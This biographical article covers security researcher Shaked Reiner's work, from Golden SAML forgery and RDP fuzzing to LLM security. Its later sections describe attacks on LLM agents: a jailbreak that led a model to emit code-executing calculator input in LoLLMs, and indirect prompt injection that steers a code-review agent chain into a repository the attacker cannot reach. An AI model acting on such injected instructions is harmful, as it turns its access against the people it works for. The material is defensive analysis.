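# Shaked Reiner's security research, from Golden SAML to large language models

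## Career, colleagues and talks

Shaked Reiner is a security researcher who began publishing in 2017 at CyberArk Labs, the research group of the identity security company CyberArk. Security researchers look for ways to break into computer systems, report them to the software's makers, and then publish them so that others can defend themselves. Reiner wrote the 2017 article that introduced Golden SAML, a method of logging in to a company's cloud services as any of its users by forging the signed statements those services trust. He later studied the security of Microsoft's remote desktop software and of decentralized identity (digital identity that its holder controls, with records on a shared ledger instead of in one company's database). Since 2024 he has written and spoken about large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He advises developers who build an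 LLM into their software to treat it as a potential attacker.

### CyberArk and its research lab

CyberArk specialises in privileged access management, according to SiliconANGLE's *Idira launches as Palo Alto Networks extends CyberArk tech* (2026). This software controls the use of a company's most powerful accounts. An administrator's account can typically create new users, read other people's files or turn off logging, so an intruder who has taken over an ordinary laptop will usually look for such an account next. Such products apply the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires. If an attacker takes over a payroll program that can read salaries but not install software, the missing permission limits the damage.

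CyberArk describes the lab as a group of "white hat hackers, intelligence experts and security leaders" who study post-exploit methods. White hat hackers attack systems to get them fixed. Post-exploit methods are what an intruder does after the first break-in, such as stealing more passwords, moving to other machines and keeping access for months. The lab also studies other subjects, and *Inside CyberArk Labs* (Thompson, 2026), a company review of the previous year's research, lists the risks of AI agents, browser vulnerabilities and the reverse engineering of security tools.

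Reiner used the principle of "assume breach", which means designing a system as if an attacker already controls part of it, in his first year of publishing at a lab that studies what happens after a break-in. In *Golden SAML* (2017), he reasoned that intruders would go for an organisation's most valuable servers, including the identity provider (the service that checks who a user is and vouches for that user to other services). He therefore recommended closer monitoring of the account that can reach the provider's signing key. In *AI Treason* (2024), he applied the same principle to LLMs, asking developers to assume that a model will act in an attacker's interest and to build protections around it.

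Reiner's employer, CyberArk, had a commercial interest in some of this advice. He recommended its Endpoint Privilege Manager at the end of the 2017 article and again in *Golden SAML Revisited* (Reiner, 2020). In *AI Treason* he named no CyberArk product, but one of his main recommendations was least privilege, the rule behind much of what the company sells. That rule is standard across the security field, so the commercial interest is more a reason to check his estimates of danger than to doubt the recommendation.

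### Titles and credit

Threatpost interviewed Reiner for *SAML Post-Intrusion Attack Mirrors 'Golden Ticket'* in November 2017 and described him as "a security researcher with CyberArk Labs". The first dated use of a senior title is in Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Campaign Focuses Attention on 'Golden SAML' Attack Vector*, which quoted him as "principal cyber researcher" on 22 December 2020. He was therefore promoted sometime in the three years between.

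Later sources word his title differently. In 2021, HITB (Hack in the Box, an international series of security conferences) still listed him as "Security Researcher", possibly from an older biography. His own slides from August of that year gave "Principal Security Researcher", as did CyberArk in 2022 and January 2023. His two LLM articles of 2024 went back to "principal cyber researcher", which looks like another name for the same rank. The second article, from 28 October 2024, is the latest dated source for his title.

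Reiner alone signed the Golden SAML article, but in it he credited the discovery to CyberArk Labs as a whole and did not separate his own share from anyone else's. Doron Naim, then a senior security researcher at the lab, helped to present the finding but did not co-write the article. He explained to Threatpost why Microsoft did not regard the attack as a vulnerability, and added that "There isn't anyone to blame here".

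### Talks and co-speakers

Reiner's main public talks run from 2021 to his webinars on AI agents.

| Date | Event | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2021 | HITB Singapore | Finding bugs in Microsoft's remote desktop software | Reiner and Or Ben-Porath |
| 2022 | CyberArk Impact | Benefits and risks of decentralized identity | Daniel Schwartzer and Reiner |
| Late 2022 | INTENT Threat Research Summit, Tel Aviv | A flaw in a decentralized identity network | Reiner |
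| Undated, probably 2025 | CyberArk Labs webinar | Attacks on AI agents | Reiner and Nil Ashkenazi |
| Undated | CyberArk webinar on BrightTALK | Threat modelling for AI agents | Reiner |

Reiner's clearest research partner is Or Ben-Porath. The two presented their fuzzing of remote desktop software in a one-hour main-track slot at HITB Singapore (Reiner and Ben-Porath, 2021, *Holding The Stick at Both Ends*). Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. On the day of the talk they also published a joint written account, *Fuzzing RDP* (Reiner and Ben-Porath, 2021). In it they explained that they first became interested in the project through virtual machines, because remote desktop is the default way to connect to Windows machines on Microsoft's cloud. The talk's slides list Ben-Porath as a security researcher, one step below Reiner's title (Ben-Porath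 and Reiner, *Holding the Stick At Both Ends*).

HITB (2021) held its Amsterdam conference online on 27 and 28 May 2021. Reiner has an HITB speaker profile from that year, but it lists no session, so the table includes no Amsterdam talk.

Daniel Schwartzer was CyberArk's chief product technologist when he and Reiner presented "Decentralized Identity: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly" at CyberArk Impact, the company's own conference. MTLC, a Massachusetts technology association, republished CyberArk's blog post based on the session. The post first describes the appeal of decentralized identity, which lets users hold their own credentials in a digital wallet, and then covers five areas of risk, from bugs in the ledger's code to users losing their private keys. There is no sign that Schwartzer took part in the vulnerability research.

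At the INTENT summit, Reiner presented similar material alone and spent most of his time on one vulnerability. Thompson (2023), in *Zero-Days in RGB Keyboards, Top DID Network Exposed*, credited the discovery to "Reiner and team" and named no other member. Thompson's account, published on 19 January 2023, gives no exact date for the summit, but he recalled attendees cheering for the World Cup finals, which puts it in the last weeks of 2022. Tal Lossos, another researcher at the lab, spoke at the same summit about a separate project on flaws in software for gaming keyboards.

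HITB is the only outside conference in the table. CyberArk hosted INTENT with the security company Checkmarx, and Impact and both webinars were CyberArk's own. The talks are a good guide to what Reiner worked on and when, but weaker evidence of how other specialists rated the work, because his employer controlled the programme for most of the talks.

### The move to language models

HITB's 2021 profile of him listed his fields as vulnerability research, operating system security and malware, but not AI. He turned to decentralized identity in 2022, and his earliest known article on LLMs is *AI Treason*, dated 2 August 2024. He did not explain the change in that article or in the one that followed in October, and his reasons are not on record.

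Two colleagues have come closest to explaining Reiner's move to LLMs. Eran Shimony, a principal security researcher at CyberArk, and Mark Cherp, who led a vulnerability team there, gave a talk at the Swiss conference Insomni'hack about FuzzyAI, the lab's tool for generating attacks on LLMs automatically. They wrote in their abstract that "our team has pivoted to address the nuances of LLMs" and that they were drawing on their experience of hunting for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. The abstract suggests that at least part of the lab changed direction together, which would make Reiner's move less of a personal departure, but he was not a speaker, and Shimony and Cherp were describing their own project.

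Reiner's later work deals with large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM cannot open a file or send an email on its own. Developers add such abilities through tools, which are pieces of ordinary code that the LLM can trigger by writing a request in a set format.

An online shop might have an LLM assistant that can track parcels. The developer describes the tracking tool in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the software adds to every session. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the LLM writes the tool's name and the order number in the required format. The surrounding program detects this format, runs the tracking code and passes the result back to the LLM, which words the answer. An agent is a system in which the LLM's output determines what the program does next and can trigger actions. In *Anatomy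 of an LLM RCE*, Reiner (2024) concluded that, because an LLM cannot run code on its own, the place to look for flaws is its connection to the software outside it.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model behave in ways its developer meant to prevent, such as writing out instructions for a crime. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a model's input. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in data that the model reads while working for someone else. A support ticket might contain a line telling the agent to send the customer's file to a stranger, and the employee who asked for a summary of the ticket would have typed nothing harmful. The two terms overlap in practice. In *AI Treason*, Reiner explained jailbreaking as manipulating a model "to behave in an unintended or harmful way", which is broad enough to cover most prompt injection, and he did not use the term "prompt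 injection" in either of his 2024 articles.

Developers often respond with guardrails, which are filters or checks on a model's inputs or outputs, such as a program that blocks any answer containing a credit card number.

Reiner is most concerned about remote code execution (the "RCE" in his October title), which lets an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's computer. The attacker can then read whatever the hijacked program can read and may be able to reach other machines. Reiner knew this class of flaw well before he turned to LLMs. The vulnerability he presented at INTENT in 2022 would have let an attacker take over every node (the computers that check and store records) in the identity networks it affected. The principles of least privilege and assume breach apply to LLMs with little change. The parcel assistant should have permission to look up orders but not to delete them,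 and its developer should plan for an attacker taking control of it.

### Work on agents, and his position since 2024

Nil Ashkenazi is Reiner's only known co-speaker on AI. RSA Conference, a large security industry event, describes Ashkenazi as a CyberArk Labs researcher who studies what goes wrong when traditional software integrates with LLMs, and who helped create FuzzyAI. Reiner had singled out the same boundary between traditional software and LLMs in October 2024. Their webinar, *Securing the rise of agentic AI*, was aimed at security managers and covered weaknesses in real agents and in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting LLMs to outside tools and data. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, so the webinar must have taken place later.

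Reiner gave the other webinar, *Agents Under Attack*, alone. His examples were agents that review code, manage support tickets and automate routine tasks. He promised to cover both their traditional weaknesses and those specific to LLMs, with live attacks on a demonstration agent. FuzzyAI connects Ashkenazi with Shimony and Cherp. Both were also colleagues of Reiner's and worked on a related problem, but he has no joint article or talk with either of them.

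Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, bought CyberArk, including CyberArk Labs, in February 2026 for $25 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. On 12 May it launched Idira, a platform that incorporates CyberArk's technology and applies the same controls to people, programs and AI agents. Idira is meant to protect against the kind of risk that Reiner's webinars describe by replacing permanent privileges with access that lasts only as long as the task. According to figures Palo Alto Networks cited, machine and AI identities outnumber human ones by 109 to 1, and 61% of requests for privileged access still end in a permanent privilege.

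It is unclear whether Reiner still works at CyberArk Labs. His last confirmed position there was principal cyber researcher, in October 2024. The webinar with Ashkenazi shows that he was active at the lab after that, but no dated source records that he left or gives him a role at Palo Alto Networks.

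## Attacks on logins, remote desktops and decentralized identity, 2017–2022

In November 2017, Reiner described Golden SAML, an attack on single sign-on. Single sign-on lets an employee log in once, at an identity provider, and then open many services without a password for each. Many companies run it on SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), a standard for sending signed statements about users from the identity provider to other services. The services that accept one provider's statements form a federation with it. A federation can link a company's own Windows network to outside services such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

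### Single sign-on in four steps

Reiner divided a SAML login into four steps:

1. The user tries to open a service, such as the AWS control panel.
2. The service writes a login request and redirects the user's browser to the identity provider.
3. The identity provider checks who the user is, with a password and perhaps a second factor such as a code sent to a phone. It then writes a statement about the user, signs it and sends it to the service through the browser.
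4. The service checks the signature and logs the user in.

The identity provider creates the signature with a private key, which it must keep secret. Each service checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. The provider and the service do not contact each other directly during the login. In the slides for the 2021 Black Hat talk *MFA-ing the Un-MFA-ble*, which credits Reiner with the name Golden SAML, the speakers called the key pair the only "glue" between the two.

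### What changes when an attacker holds the key

An attacker who has stolen the private key can write and sign a statement without involving the identity provider, then present it to the service. The check in step four succeeds because the signature is genuine. The attacker also chooses the statement's contents, including the username, permissions and validity period, and some services will admit a user who does not exist.

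Changing passwords does not stop Golden SAML, because the identity provider checks the password only in step three, which the attacker skips. Two-factor login usually fails for the same reason. But Reiner added in his 2020 article that if the service itself checks the second factor after receiving the signed statement, the attacker still has to pass that check.

The forgery is also hard to notice. The attacker can produce the statement on their own computer, so the identity provider has no record of it, and the login looks normal in the service's logs. Reiner pointed out that the attacker can also impersonate an employee whose usual work includes the action the attacker wants to take. If someone in finance downloads the payroll file every month, a forged login in that person's name will attract little attention.

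The company can shut the attacker out only by replacing the signing key, and every service in the federation must then accept the new one. Until a service does so, it will reject genuine logins, as the consultancy Wavestone pointed out in *Decoding cyberark’s “golden SAML” attack*, its analysis of Reiner's article. Companies therefore have a reason to put off the change, and Reiner wrote in 2020 that they almost never replaced these keys.

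### The golden ticket and shimit

Reiner took the name from the "golden ticket", an older attack introduced by Benjamin Delpy, who wrote the hacking tool Mimikatz. The golden ticket works against Kerberos, a login system used inside Windows networks. Kerberos gives users tickets that prove their identity, and an attacker who steals the key that protects those tickets can make their own. Roger Grimes, a security writer, had argued in 2014 that the attacker was really forging the ticket office and not the tickets. Reiner described his own attack the same way, since the attacker in effect becomes the identity provider.

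The main difference is that a golden ticket gives access to one internal network, while a golden SAML works on every service in the federation, including cloud services that other companies run.

CyberArk released a demonstration tool, shimit, with the article. The person running it supplies a signing key they already have, and the tool writes and signs a statement for a chosen user, then exchanges it for temporary AWS credentials. Reiner found that he could make a statement valid for as long as he liked, but AWS refused any generated more than five minutes earlier. This stops an attacker from saving statements for later, but it is a small obstacle to one who still has the key, because they can sign a new statement whenever they need one.

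### The dispute over whether it is a vulnerability

Reiner wrote that Golden SAML was "not a vulnerability per se" in SAML, AWS or Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft's identity provider software. An attacker must already have broken into the company to get the signing key. Reiner compared Golden SAML to the golden ticket, which software makers did not treat as a vulnerability because it required administrator access. He argued that attackers got that access anyway and then used golden tickets to stay in networks for years. He expected them to use Golden SAML the same way, and recommended that companies replace the signing key periodically and automatically and monitor the account that could access it.

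SecurityBrief UK's *'Golden SAML' attack technique can bypass authentication controls* (2017) reported that the technique posed a serious risk and that "vendors are not doing much about it". It said Reiner had complained that vendors were not applying fixes. In his own article, however, Reiner's remark about vendors referred to the golden ticket, and he said only that Golden SAML was "rather similar".

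Wavestone found the article's tone alarmist. It blamed "questionable design choices" in SAML and noted that stealing a private key would undermine any system relying on signed messages, which was not a new idea. It still rated the impact as high. Its preferred defence was a hardware security module, a separate device that holds the key and does the signing, so the key never leaves it.

Microsoft had already declined to act on a similar warning from one of its own engineers. In June 2024 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris had found the weakness while investigating a 2016 break-in. The company's security response team reasoned that an attacker would first need access to a server on the customer's premises. The team considered that server the "security boundary" and held that moving from there into the cloud did not cross another one. Harris proposed that customers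 turn off a single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a long-term solution. He said product managers refused, partly because they feared losing government business. Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings but said its assessment was "aligned with the industry consensus".

CyberArk's own account gives that defence some support. Lavi Lazarovitz of CyberArk told ProPublica that before publishing the technique, the firm had described it to a private group of about ten researchers, at least one of them from Microsoft. The researchers asked what the big deal was, and CyberArk's contacts at Microsoft in Israel reacted similarly.

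The US National Security Agency later sided with Microsoft on this point, stating in *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) that such techniques alone "do not constitute vulnerabilities" in the design of SAML or of the identity services. The agency also warned that a federation is only as secure as the on-site machines that sign its statements.

They all accepted that the attacker needs to break in first, but Harris and Microsoft disagreed about who should act on the remaining risk. Software makers fix vulnerabilities, but customers are largely responsible for defending against a technique, and many had never heard of this one. Reiner was more careful than the headlines. He did not accuse Microsoft of a bug, but he did not accept that the attack was unimportant because it required an earlier break-in. Harris's account means that Reiner and his colleagues were the first to name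 and publish the attack but probably not the first to find it.

### SolarWinds

In December 2020 investigators revealed that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. US officials blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers went further into a small number of them. In some of these networks they stole the signing key and forged SAML statements to reach email and files in the cloud.

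Reiner commented on the technique to Dark Reading on 22 December. Once attackers have the signing certificate, he said, forging an identity is "a rather easy process", and "No changes in users' credentials can help". A week later he published *Golden SAML Revisited*, in which he called the technique the most innovative part of the operation and said this was its first documented use. He now advised companies to check the SAML logins recorded by a service against the identity provider's logs. If the provider has no record of issuing the statement, someone has probably forged it. He also recommended looking for statements with unusually long lifetimes and keeping the signing key in a hardware security module.

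It is uncertain whether this was the first real use. A Microsoft lobbyist told Senator Ron Wyden that Golden SAML "had never been used in an actual attack", according to a February 2021 Reuters report carried by NDTV. But the NSA's full advisory said attackers had known and used the forgery technique "since at least 2017", as the security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted in *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*. The agency gave no earlier case in that passage, so it is safest to read Reiner's description as covering only publicly known attacks.

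Golden SAML was also only one part of the operation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021) that it was relevant in only 15% of the cases Microsoft had investigated, and that in each of those the intruders already had elevated privileges. ProPublica put the number of cases identified by then at 60, so 15% would be about nine. Smith had an interest in a low figure, and a count of victims does not measure the damage. Wyden's staff said that one of the victims was the US Treasury, which lost emails from dozens of officials.

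After the attack Microsoft advised customers to turn off the feature that Harris had wanted to disable three years earlier, ProPublica reported.

### Silver SAML, and the technique in 2026

Reiner predicted in December 2020 that Golden SAML would become more common, because companies were moving services to the cloud and the SolarWinds attack had drawn attention to the method. A February 2024 article from The Hacker News, republished by Vulners, described real-world attacks with the method as rare. Forged logins are hard to detect, so the true number may be higher, but there is no public evidence that the method spread as he expected over those three years.

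In the same month, the security company Semperis (2024) described a variant of Golden SAML called Silver SAML. After SolarWinds, the US government's cybersecurity agency had encouraged organisations to move SAML logins from their own servers to a cloud identity provider such as Microsoft's Entra ID. Semperis reported that this did not fully protect them. Entra ID can generate a signing key that nobody can export, but some companies generate a key elsewhere and upload it. An attacker who finds a copy of that key can forge statements just as in Golden SAML.

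In Semperis' *Don't Fall Victim to Silver SAML*, the researcher Eric Woodruff explained that Golden SAML attackers mostly wanted to get from AD FS into Microsoft's cloud, while Silver SAML lets attackers get from Entra ID into business applications such as Salesforce and Workday. The simplest defence is to use only keys that Entra ID has generated. Semperis rated the risk as moderate, or severe if the attacker reaches a critical application.

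Golden SAML still works. Mathew (2026), in *The 'Ghost' in the Database*, an article published in July by the security company Mandiant, called it "one of the most effective methods" for forging identities in Microsoft's systems. During an authorised test attack on a client, Mandiant obtained an active signing key and forged a statement for a Global Administrator, and Entra ID accepted it. Mathew's assessment is about how well the technique works, not how often criminals use it, so it does not support Reiner's forecast.

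Like Reiner, Mathew recommended storing the key in hardware and comparing the two sets of logs. He also warned about replacing keys by hand. The client had installed a new key without updating the AD FS configuration, which left the system's own records out of date. Periodic replacement, which Reiner had proposed in 2017, therefore helps only if administrators complete every step.

### Fuzzing both ends of a remote desktop connection

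Unlike Golden SAML, Reiner's 2021 project with Or Ben-Porath was a search for programming errors. They tested the client and server programs for Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), which lets a person see and operate a distant Windows computer. The server runs on the distant computer, and the client runs on the one the person is using. A flaw in the server could let an attacker into a company's machine from the internet. A flaw in the client could let an attacker who already controls a server take over an administrator's computer when the administrator connects.

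The two researchers used WinAFL, a fuzzing tool that records which parts of the target's code each input causes to run and uses that record to guide how it alters later inputs. Such tools usually feed files to a program on the same machine. RDP was harder to test because messages had to travel over a live connection, and each connection has separate channels for things like sound and camera images, each handled by different code. The researchers divided the job between two programs: the fuzzer ran alongside the target and generated the test messages, and a second program at the other end of the connection sent them. They marked their own messages so that WinAFL would ignore the ordinary traffic.

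They also had the fuzzer send several messages in a row, since many bugs appear only after a particular sequence. Most of the bugs they found took at least two messages to trigger.

The client setup ran about 50 to 100 tests a second, which the researchers called "by no means fast", and the server setup ran roughly a tenth as many. The first crash came after about a week, and they could not reproduce it. They often could not reproduce crashes, probably because an earlier test had left the connection in an unusual state.

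Reiner and Ben-Porath reported "a handful of bugs" and described two, both in the code for sound. A malicious server could crash the client by sending a long list of audio formats, replacing it with a shorter one and then referring to an entry that no longer existed. A message with a wrongly stated size could make the server read past the end of the message. They gave no CVE numbers, which identify known vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. They wrote that they had hoped to find a way to run their own code remotely but had not. The more lasting results were their method and code, which they published for others to use on similar targets.

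### Decentralized identity and CVE-2022-31020

In 2022 Reiner returned to identity, this time in its decentralized form. A user generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one on the shared ledger. They then prove who they are by signing with the private key, and anyone can check the signature against the ledger. In the first part of a two-part article, Reiner (2022), in *Decentralized Identity Attack Surface*, listed three places to attack that come with this design and two that it shares with older systems:

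- the code of the nodes;
- the user's trust in a node, since most people cannot store the whole ledger and have to believe what one node reports;
- the storage of private keys;
- what happens after login, such as the theft of the token that keeps a user logged in;
- ordinary web vulnerabilities in the supporting software.

He illustrated the problem of trust with Microsoft's Entra Verified ID. By default, the official software library for its identity network looked up identities through a node that Microsoft ran, so developers who kept that setting were again relying on one company. CyberArk Labs also found an error that could send a node into an endless loop while looking up an identity. The effect was mild because the node could still answer other requests, and the developers fixed the error.

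The second part covered a far more serious flaw, CVE-2022-31020, in Hyperledger Indy. Indy is open-source software for running identity ledgers, and the best-known network built on it was Sovrin, a public service run by a nonprofit foundation. Reiner noticed an undocumented option while reading the code that handles requests to upgrade nodes. A node passed part of such a request to its operating system before checking whether the sender had permission, so an attacker could run code of their choice on the node. The node also forwarded the request to the others, so a single message could compromise the whole network.

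The nodes held no private user data worth stealing, but an attacker who controlled enough of them could rewrite the ledger. Reiner put that number at nine for Sovrin. The attacker could then take over someone's identity by replacing that person's public key on the ledger with the attacker's own. As in Golden SAML, the attacker would not need the victim's secret, because they would control the record that others use to check it.

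Reiner gave the flaw a severity of 10 out of 10. The project's notice, Hyperledger's *Remote code execution in Indy-Node's pool-upgrade transaction* (2022), rated it critical, with component ratings that produce the same score. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates it 8.8 in *CVE-2022-31020 Detail*. This lower score assumes that the attacker needs basic privileges and that the damage stays within the component attacked. OSV's *GHSA-r6v9-p59m-gj2p* (2022) gives 6.5, but it counts only the loss of service, which seems inconsistent with its own description of remote code execution. The choice between 10 and 8.8 depends mainly on whether a complete outsider could send the request. Reiner wrote that anyone could, but the NVD entry's workaround is to refuse new identities to untrusted users, which implies that the attacker needed an identity on the ledger.

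The flaw affected Indy's node software up to version 1.12.4. CyberArk reported it on 2 May 2022, and the Indy team issued a fix on 31 May. Version 1.12.5 checks the sender's permission before it processes an upgrade request and cleans the text of the request. In August, the team installed the fix on the networks it worked with, before the public disclosure on 2 September. A US government assessment from April 2025, included in GCVE's *Remote code execution in Indy's NODE_UPGRADE transaction* (2022), lists exploitation as "none".

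## His case for treating a language model as a potential attacker

Reiner set out his views on LLMs in three articles for CyberArk. He made the general argument in *AI Treason* (August 2024), then applied it to a calculator in *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (October 2024) and to a group of agents that review code in *Agents Under Attack* (April 2025).

### The argument of *AI Treason*

Reiner did not lay his argument out formally, but it has two premises and a conclusion:

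1. Attackers will always be able to manipulate an LLM.
2. The harm they can do by manipulating it depends on what it can reach.
3. Developers should therefore apply "assume breach" to the LLM and design the software as if the LLM worked for an attacker.

He based his claim that manipulation always works on published research, mainly a study in which a combination of known jailbreaks succeeded against leading models almost every time. He added that new methods were appearing every month. This growing supply makes blocking jailbreaks one by one a poor plan for developers. He also thought the field still had no generally accepted way to build an LLM into other software securely.

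Reiner borrowed the term "screenshot attack" from Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about LLMs, to explain why the harm varies. A user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to commit a crime can post a screenshot and embarrass the company, or can follow the instructions, which Reiner said were available on the internet anyway. He considered this undesirable but "not too bad".

The same manipulation is much more serious if the LLM can query a database, call outside services or reach other machines on the network. An attacker who controls a shop's chatbot can make it say something offensive. If the chatbot can also search the order database, the attacker may be able to get every customer's address. Reiner's own example was Vanna AI, a program that uses an LLM to query databases. The researcher Tong Liu had shown that an attacker could run code through it by typing a request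 in ordinary language.

Reiner was concerned that a developer cannot know who is steering the model at a given moment. He did not argue that LLMs have hostile aims of their own. He shortened his design advice to "LLM == attacker", using the programmer's sign for "is equal to". The advice would hold even if a jailbreak worked only once in a hundred attempts, because an attacker who could keep trying would probably get through.

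### Six design guidelines

Reiner then gave six guidelines based on established security practice and CyberArk's experience building LLMs into its own systems. He explained only some of them, but the reasons for the others follow from his argument.

- **Never use an LLM as a security boundary.** A system prompt that forbids the LLM to reveal salaries will not stop someone who can manipulate the LLM. The developer should withhold access to the salaries instead.
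- **Follow least privilege.** An attacker who controls the LLM gains whatever access it has, so less access means less damage.
- **Make the LLM act as the end user.** If it has only the permissions of the person using it, that person gains no extra access by manipulating it.
- **Sanitise its output.** Other software may treat the LLM's text as code. A web page could run a script contained in an answer, for example, so the developer should check the text or remove the dangerous parts first. Reiner called this step "critical".
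- **Use a sandbox if the LLM has to run code.** A sandbox is an enclosed environment with little or no access to the rest of the machine, which limits what hostile code can damage.
- **Sanitise the training data.** A model can repeat things it saw in training, so attackers may be able to extract any secrets left in the data.

Most of these guidelines limit what the LLM can access or what other software does with its output, and none depends on making the model harder to manipulate, so they remain useful when a developer switches models.

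Giving the LLM only the end user's permissions protects against a hostile user. It works less well against indirect prompt injection, because the LLM has an innocent user's permissions while it reads the attacker's instructions. The developer then has to rely on the other limits.

### A calculator that ran code

LoLLMs, short for Lord of Large Language Models, is a free program that gives users one interface to many models. Its developers included a calculator tool for the LLM to use. Reiner followed a request through the five parts of this arrangement:

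1. The system prompt describes the calculator to the LLM and sets the format for using it.
2. The user types a mathematical expression.
3. The LLM writes a request in the set format, containing the calculator's name and the expression.
4. Ordinary Python code finds the request in the LLM's text, looks up the calculator and runs it on the expression.
5. The LLM receives the result and words an answer for the user.

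The error was in the calculator code, which passed the expression to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. Given "2 + 2", eval returns 4, but it will also run an expression that deletes a file. The developers had tried to prevent this with a sandbox that removed Python's built-in functions and left only the mathematical ones. The sandbox was too weak because even a simple Python value has links to other parts of the language. An attacker could follow those links to regain the ability to load other modules, including one that sends commands to the operating system. Reiner used a publicly known method to do this.

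He still had to get his expression to the calculator, and for that he needed the LLM to write the request. His first two attempts failed. He thought the safety training of the OpenAI model he was using was probably the reason. On the third attempt the model wrote the request, apparently without recognising its purpose, and Reiner's code ran on the server. (He named the model as GPT-4 Turbo when describing his set-up, but as GPT-4o when describing the attempts.)

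The model's training was therefore an obstacle, but the developers of LoLLMs could not rely on it. Their program works with many models, and Reiner noted that each would require a different jailbreak. The faulty calculator was the same whichever model a user chose. If it had followed the guideline about sanitising output and accepted only numbers, operators and the names of mathematical functions, it would have rejected his expression however well he had manipulated the LLM.

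According to Reiner, an attacker could then extract data from the LLM, plant a backdoor in it or exploit the other tools connected to it. They could also ignore the LLM and use the usual post-exploit methods.

### The record of the LoLLMs flaw

Reiner reported the flaw, numbered CVE-2024-6982, and the developers fixed it. According to GCVE (2025), the number dates from 22 July 2024, eleven days before *AI Treason* appeared, so Reiner probably knew of the LoLLMs flaw when he published the general argument. The CVE record became public on 20 March 2025, almost five months after his article about the flaw.

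The record rates the flaw's severity at 8.4 out of 10. Although the record's title refers to remote code execution, the score assumes that the attacker has local access to the machine. This may be because the server runs by default at an address that only its own computer can reach, as described on PyPI's *Lord of Large Language Models (LoLLMs)* page. If the score assumed network access instead, with the other ratings unchanged, it would be 9.8. There is no sign of real attacks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-6982* (2025) puts the estimated chance of exploitation below 1% and shows that the flaw is not on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited.

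Databases list different versions as the fix for the flaw. GCVE lists all versions before 9.10 as affected and 9.10 as the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6982* (2025) also gives 9.10 in its description but lists 11.0.0 as the version to install. The difference probably comes from PyPI, the public catalogue from which most people install Python packages. Its releases jump from 9.5.1 to 11.0.0, so 11.0.0 was the first fixed version its users could install.

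The vulnerability database OSV marked its copy of the record as withdrawn on 4 May 2026. OSV's *CVE-2024-6982* (2025) gives no reason, but the withdrawal was probably routine cleanup. According to OSV's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the database automatically withdraws a record when it disappears from a cloud storage source, and this record came from such a source. About a minute earlier, OSV had also withdrawn its record of CVE-2024-5824, a different LoLLMs flaw. Neither record listed the affected versions, and OSV's own CVE records cover only flaws it can match to particular versions in a public code repository (Lowe, 2026, *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data*).

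Nobody appears to have retracted the finding itself. OSV's *Vulnerability Database* still lists the flaw under two other identifiers, and OpenCVE shows the original CVE record as published.

### Four agents and two routes of attack

The LoLLMs example involved one LLM and one tool. In *Agents Under Attack*, Reiner examined a system in which several agents pass work to one another. His demonstration system reviews and repairs a company's code on GitHub, a service that stores code in repositories, usually one for each project. It scans regularly for changes, and when it finds one, four agents work in turn:

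- The code review agent compares the changed code with company policy, lists any problems and decides whether to review it again.
- The analysis agent chooses which repository to fix and which problems matter most.
- The developer agent rewrites the code.
- The commit agent saves the new code in a separate branch of the repository and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change.

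Reiner explained that dividing the work lets developers give each agent only the permissions it needs.

This system is still software running on a server, so it can be attacked in traditional ways. Someone who breaks into the server can steal the agents' GitHub credentials or change the program so that it ignores the LLM. Someone who tampers with the software before the company installs it can rewrite the system prompts or substitute a different model. Reiner covered these attacks briefly because they are not specific to agents. He recommended the usual protections, such as keeping credentials in a vault, checking the code for tampering and monitoring the system.

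The other route is through the text the LLM reads. Reiner expected attackers of agents to rely more on indirect prompt injection, because agents take in so much outside material. The code review agent has to read whatever employees add to a repository, so anyone who can add a file can include instructions for it to read.

### Six attacks through the LLM

Reiner described six attacks of this kind. He recommended guardrails and adversarial testing (trying known attacks on one's own system) against all six, and more specific defences for each.

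| Attack | Effect on the code review system | Specific defences |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing sensitive information | The developer agent copies its system prompt or other secrets into the code it writes | Validate the LLM's output |
| Manipulating the control flow | The code review agent reports no problems, so bad code passes | Limit the LLM's decisions |
| Jailbreaking downstream agents | The code review agent passes the attacker's instructions to the analysis agent | Limit the LLM's decisions |
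| Exploiting excessive permissions | The agents change a repository that the attacker cannot access | Least privilege; limit the LLM's decisions |
| Exhausting resources | The code review agent repeats its work until the system reaches a limit | Limit the use of resources |
| Remote code execution | The commit agent chooses a branch name containing a command, which the server runs | Validate the LLM's output |

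The remote code execution attack exploits the same mistake found in LoLLMs. The program inserts a name written by the LLM into a command without checking that it is only a name.

Limits on resources stop an attacker from keeping the review agent running until the company has used up its quota with the LLM's provider. But the attacker can still use up the allowance for a job, and the system will then fail to deliver any fixes. Reiner also warned that if agents have a memory that lasts between jobs, an attacker's instructions can remain there and affect later work.

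### From the documentation to a protected product

The attack on excessive permissions shows most clearly how agents can weaken a company's existing controls. Reiner imagined an attacker who can edit only the company's documentation repository and has no access to a more important repository that contains a product's code.

The attacker adds a file to the documentation. The file contains a problem for the system to find and text addressed to the LLM. The scan detects the new file and starts the agents. The code review agent reads the file and passes on its findings. When the analysis agent decides which repository to fix, the attacker's text leads it to name the product's repository. The developer agent then prepares changes to the product, and the commit agent submits them using its own access. Reiner added that with a further injection the attacker might be able to control what the changes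 contained.

The commit agent has access to every repository because its job requires it. The attacker uses that access by influencing an agent earlier in the chain, without stealing a password or breaking into GitHub.

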